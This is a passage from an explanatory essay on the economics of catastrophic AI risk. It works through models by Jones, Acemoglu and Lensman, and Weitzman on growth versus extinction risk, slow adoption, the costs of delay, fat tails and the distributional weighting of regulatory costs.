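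People disagree widely about how effectively spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that early spending reduces it about 20 times as much per dollar as in Jones's baseline. At that rate, even a 1 percent risk would justify a lot of spending.

### What future people add

Shulman and Thornley think the usual argument from future generations would justify too much. If the loss of all future people would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or cut pensions to build sealed underground colonies, but voters would reject a government that did this.

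They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass the test and later ones add less. Suppose a dangerous engineered outbreak has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance of ending civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

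In the corrected version of Jones's model, counting future people also raises the budget proportionally more than it raises safety. At a 10 percent risk, counting as many future people as there are people today raises the best amount to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year, but the share of the avoidable risk eliminated rises only from 67 to 87 percent. This pattern depends on Jones's assumption that returns diminish steadily.

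Some people value humanity's survival for its own sake, and Shulman and Thornley would include what those people are willing to pay for it. An average of $5 a year per American would fund $1.65 billion a year of measures such as refuges, which would protect few people now but help survivors rebuild. Including this willingness to pay seems a fair way to count future people without letting them override everyone else. But the amount may be unstable. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 percent after a prompt to consider the long term.

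Discounting for extinction risk can also undervalue rules that reduce that risk. If humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, a benefit a century away has only a 37 percent chance of reaching anyone, and an analyst might raise the discount rate to allow for that. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the chance of survival separately for each option. A rule that halved the yearly risk would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37 to 61 percent, and that increase is a benefit of the rule.

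### Growth against the risk of extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". Society should continue until

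value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth ÷ risk = 10

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at $250,000, about six times average consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while being alive matters just as much. The elasticity of marginal utility determines how quickly the ratio rises. Jones gives results for elasticities of 1, 2 and 3, and the same formula gives the row for 1.4, the value in the 2023 circular.

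| Elasticity | Years of AI growth | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 2.6 times | 9 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2 percent |

Anyone who supports steep income weights should therefore be cautious about risking lives for growth, since both positions follow from the idea that extra money matters less to richer people. The risk figure matters even more than the elasticity. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side of the formula is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the technology at all.

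In Jones's second model, AI is a single gamble that can extend life as well as raise income. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, people with an elasticity of 2 should accept a catastrophic risk of up to 4.9 percent. If it also halves the death rate, they should accept up to 29 percent, because extra years of life, unlike extra income, don't lose value as people get richer. At an elasticity of 1.4, the two limits are about 12 and 36 percent.

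The high limits on acceptable risk come from a comparison between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the technology is safer may be better than either. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay extending the model, adds the option of pausing for safety work and finds that economic growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### Adopting a technology slowly

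Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examined waiting directly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and the damage grows with its capabilities. Once a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch when

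yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value of the later losses

In their example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have switched to the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output. If no disaster has appeared, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy lets the safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

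Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising result that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly depends heavily on their discount rate of 4 percent. At that rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 3.8 percent a year forever is worth $500 today, but only $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent. The order reverses with a 7 percent rate and their other numbers unchanged, as full adoption then takes about 20 years for the faster-improving technology and 28 for the slower one. They also find that faster improvement speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

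In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this but require detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman see the EU's high-risk list as a version of this approach, though the AI Act mostly sets conditions for high-risk uses instead of banning them.

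Their argument fits uses of AI that are hard to reverse better than uses that are easy to reverse. An employer can stop using a screening tool within days, but a developer that has published a powerful AI model can't recall the copies. The argument also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, limited trials are worth more than waiting, as in Gibson and Tang's idea of treating a rule as an option.

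### What delay costs

Suppose AI would add one percentage point to US growth, and a rule delays that by a year. If the economy never catches up, income will be about 1 percent lower in every later year, a loss of around $280 billion a year at today's GDP. Ignoring later growth, the permanent loss is worth about $14 trillion at a 2 percent discount rate and $4 trillion at 7 percent. If each death avoided is valued at $12 million, the delay would have to cut the risk of mass death by about 0.35 percentage points to break even at the 2 percent rate, and by about 0.1 points at 7 percent. A cut of 0.01 points would be worth only $396 billion, though that could exceed the loss if the economy caught up within a year or two.

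Delay can also cause deaths. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would lower that number by 1 percent, a one-year delay would cause 30,000 deaths, nearly as many as the 33,000 expected deaths that the rule prevents. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, though, while the average American has around 40 years left. If each person harmed by the delay loses ten years of life, the total loss is 300,000 years, compared with about 1.3 million that the rule saves.

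These figures are invented, but an assessment needs estimates of the same quantities. A rule that requires safety tests while development continues may delay the benefits of AI by a few weeks, and a general halt may delay them by years. The risk reduction also depends on how people use the time. A pause that produces no better safety methods loses the benefits of AI in the meantime and postpones the danger without reducing it.

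### Probabilities without a record

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the probabilities come from judgment. Ord estimates a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it leads to such a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative of those they use, and that small changes in wording led to implausibly different answers in an earlier survey of researchers.

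An assessment must include the change in risk that a rule causes, which even a perfect estimate of the total risk would not provide. A strict rule might raise the risk by pushing development toward less careful companies or countries. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.02 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.004 percentage points, worth $158 billion. If the odds are even, the expected benefit is zero. Officials who disagree slightly about those odds can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a rule that costs $100 billion.

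The $12 million figure is a further source of doubt. It comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, so it fits a cut of 0.01 points reasonably well but a cut of 1 point badly. For the larger cut, it implies that each person would pay $120,000, more than a year's GDP per person. It also adds nothing extra for everyone dying at once. In Jones's models, the certain death of 10 percent of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people would consider the extinction risk worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

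### When tiny chances dominate the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that very bad outcomes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster cuts incomes to a tenth, a 0.1 percent chance that it cuts them to a hundredth, and so on. At an elasticity of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much each time income falls tenfold, so the expected value of having a dollar after the disaster is

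0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …

The sum grows without limit. If the probability fell a thousandfold at each step instead, the terms would shrink and the total would be about 1.1. Statisticians call the first pattern a "fat tail". In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that fat tails are hard to avoid when people must infer the range of possible outcomes from limited evidence, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption that depends on the value of civilization's survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the analyst has to consider consumption losses of up to 99 percent, and if it is 1,000 times, losses of up to 99.9 percent.

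*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) reviews the objections to the theorem. One is that the theorem concerns only the first dollar moved safely into the future. After people have moved enough dollars, the next one has a finite value, so the best amount to save is finite too. Millner replies that no climate policy delivers a dollar with certainty, and that without certainty the value can again be infinite. Millner accepts another objection, that the infinite value depends on the standard formula for the value of consumption and disappears with a different one. But somebody then has to choose how bad the end of civilization is. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

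An ordinary assessment that values each life at $12 million would value all American lives at about $4 quadrillion, so eliminating a 1 in a billion chance of losing them all would be worth $4 million. Tiny chances can't dominate the total unless the analyst also counts vast numbers of future people, in which case maximizing expected value can favor almost any long shot. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a different decision rule that would probably still require taking some long shots with odds as low as 1 in a billion, if enough value is at stake.

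*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that total and permanent ruin is an infinite harm, so no finite gain can justify any chance of it. Like a zero discount rate, this can put infinite losses on both sides of the sum, because refusing a technology can also risk ruin, for instance if AI would have helped stop a pandemic.

### Who bears each side

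Suppose a rule on the most capable AI models costs $600 billion in lost income and lowers the chance of mass death by 0.01 percentage points, worth $396 billion. The table applies the 2023 weights, which change only the cost:

| Who loses the $600 billion | Weighted cost | Net total |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in the ordinary sum | $600 billion | −$204 billion |
| Owners on $200,000 | $152 billion | +$244 billion |
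| Consumers on $75,000 | $600 billion | −$204 billion |
| Workers on $50,000 | $1,058 billion | −$662 billion |

The rule passes only if the households that bear the cost have incomes above about $101,000. In the early years the loss would probably fall mainly on owners, who would have earned the profits. Later, competition would have passed more of the gains to consumers through lower prices, so a long delay would hurt people on ordinary incomes more. Delay would hurt some workers and help others, because AI would raise some wages and eliminate some jobs.

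Later generations would also lose the extra growth, but that loss counts for less under distributional weights if they are rich. They have the most to lose from extinction.

Americans bear the cost of an American rule, but it protects people everywhere. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for one country can be worthwhile for several that share the cost. If an AI disaster would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 expected deaths, about 4 percent of them American.

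Poor people may also want to take more risk than rich people. In Jones's first model, with an elasticity of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone with twice the average consumption wouldn't want to use AI at all. Someone with half the average would want more than 11 years of AI growth and would accept a total risk of about 11 percent. This assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains went only to the owners of AI companies, the person with half the average would face the same chance of death and get nothing in return.
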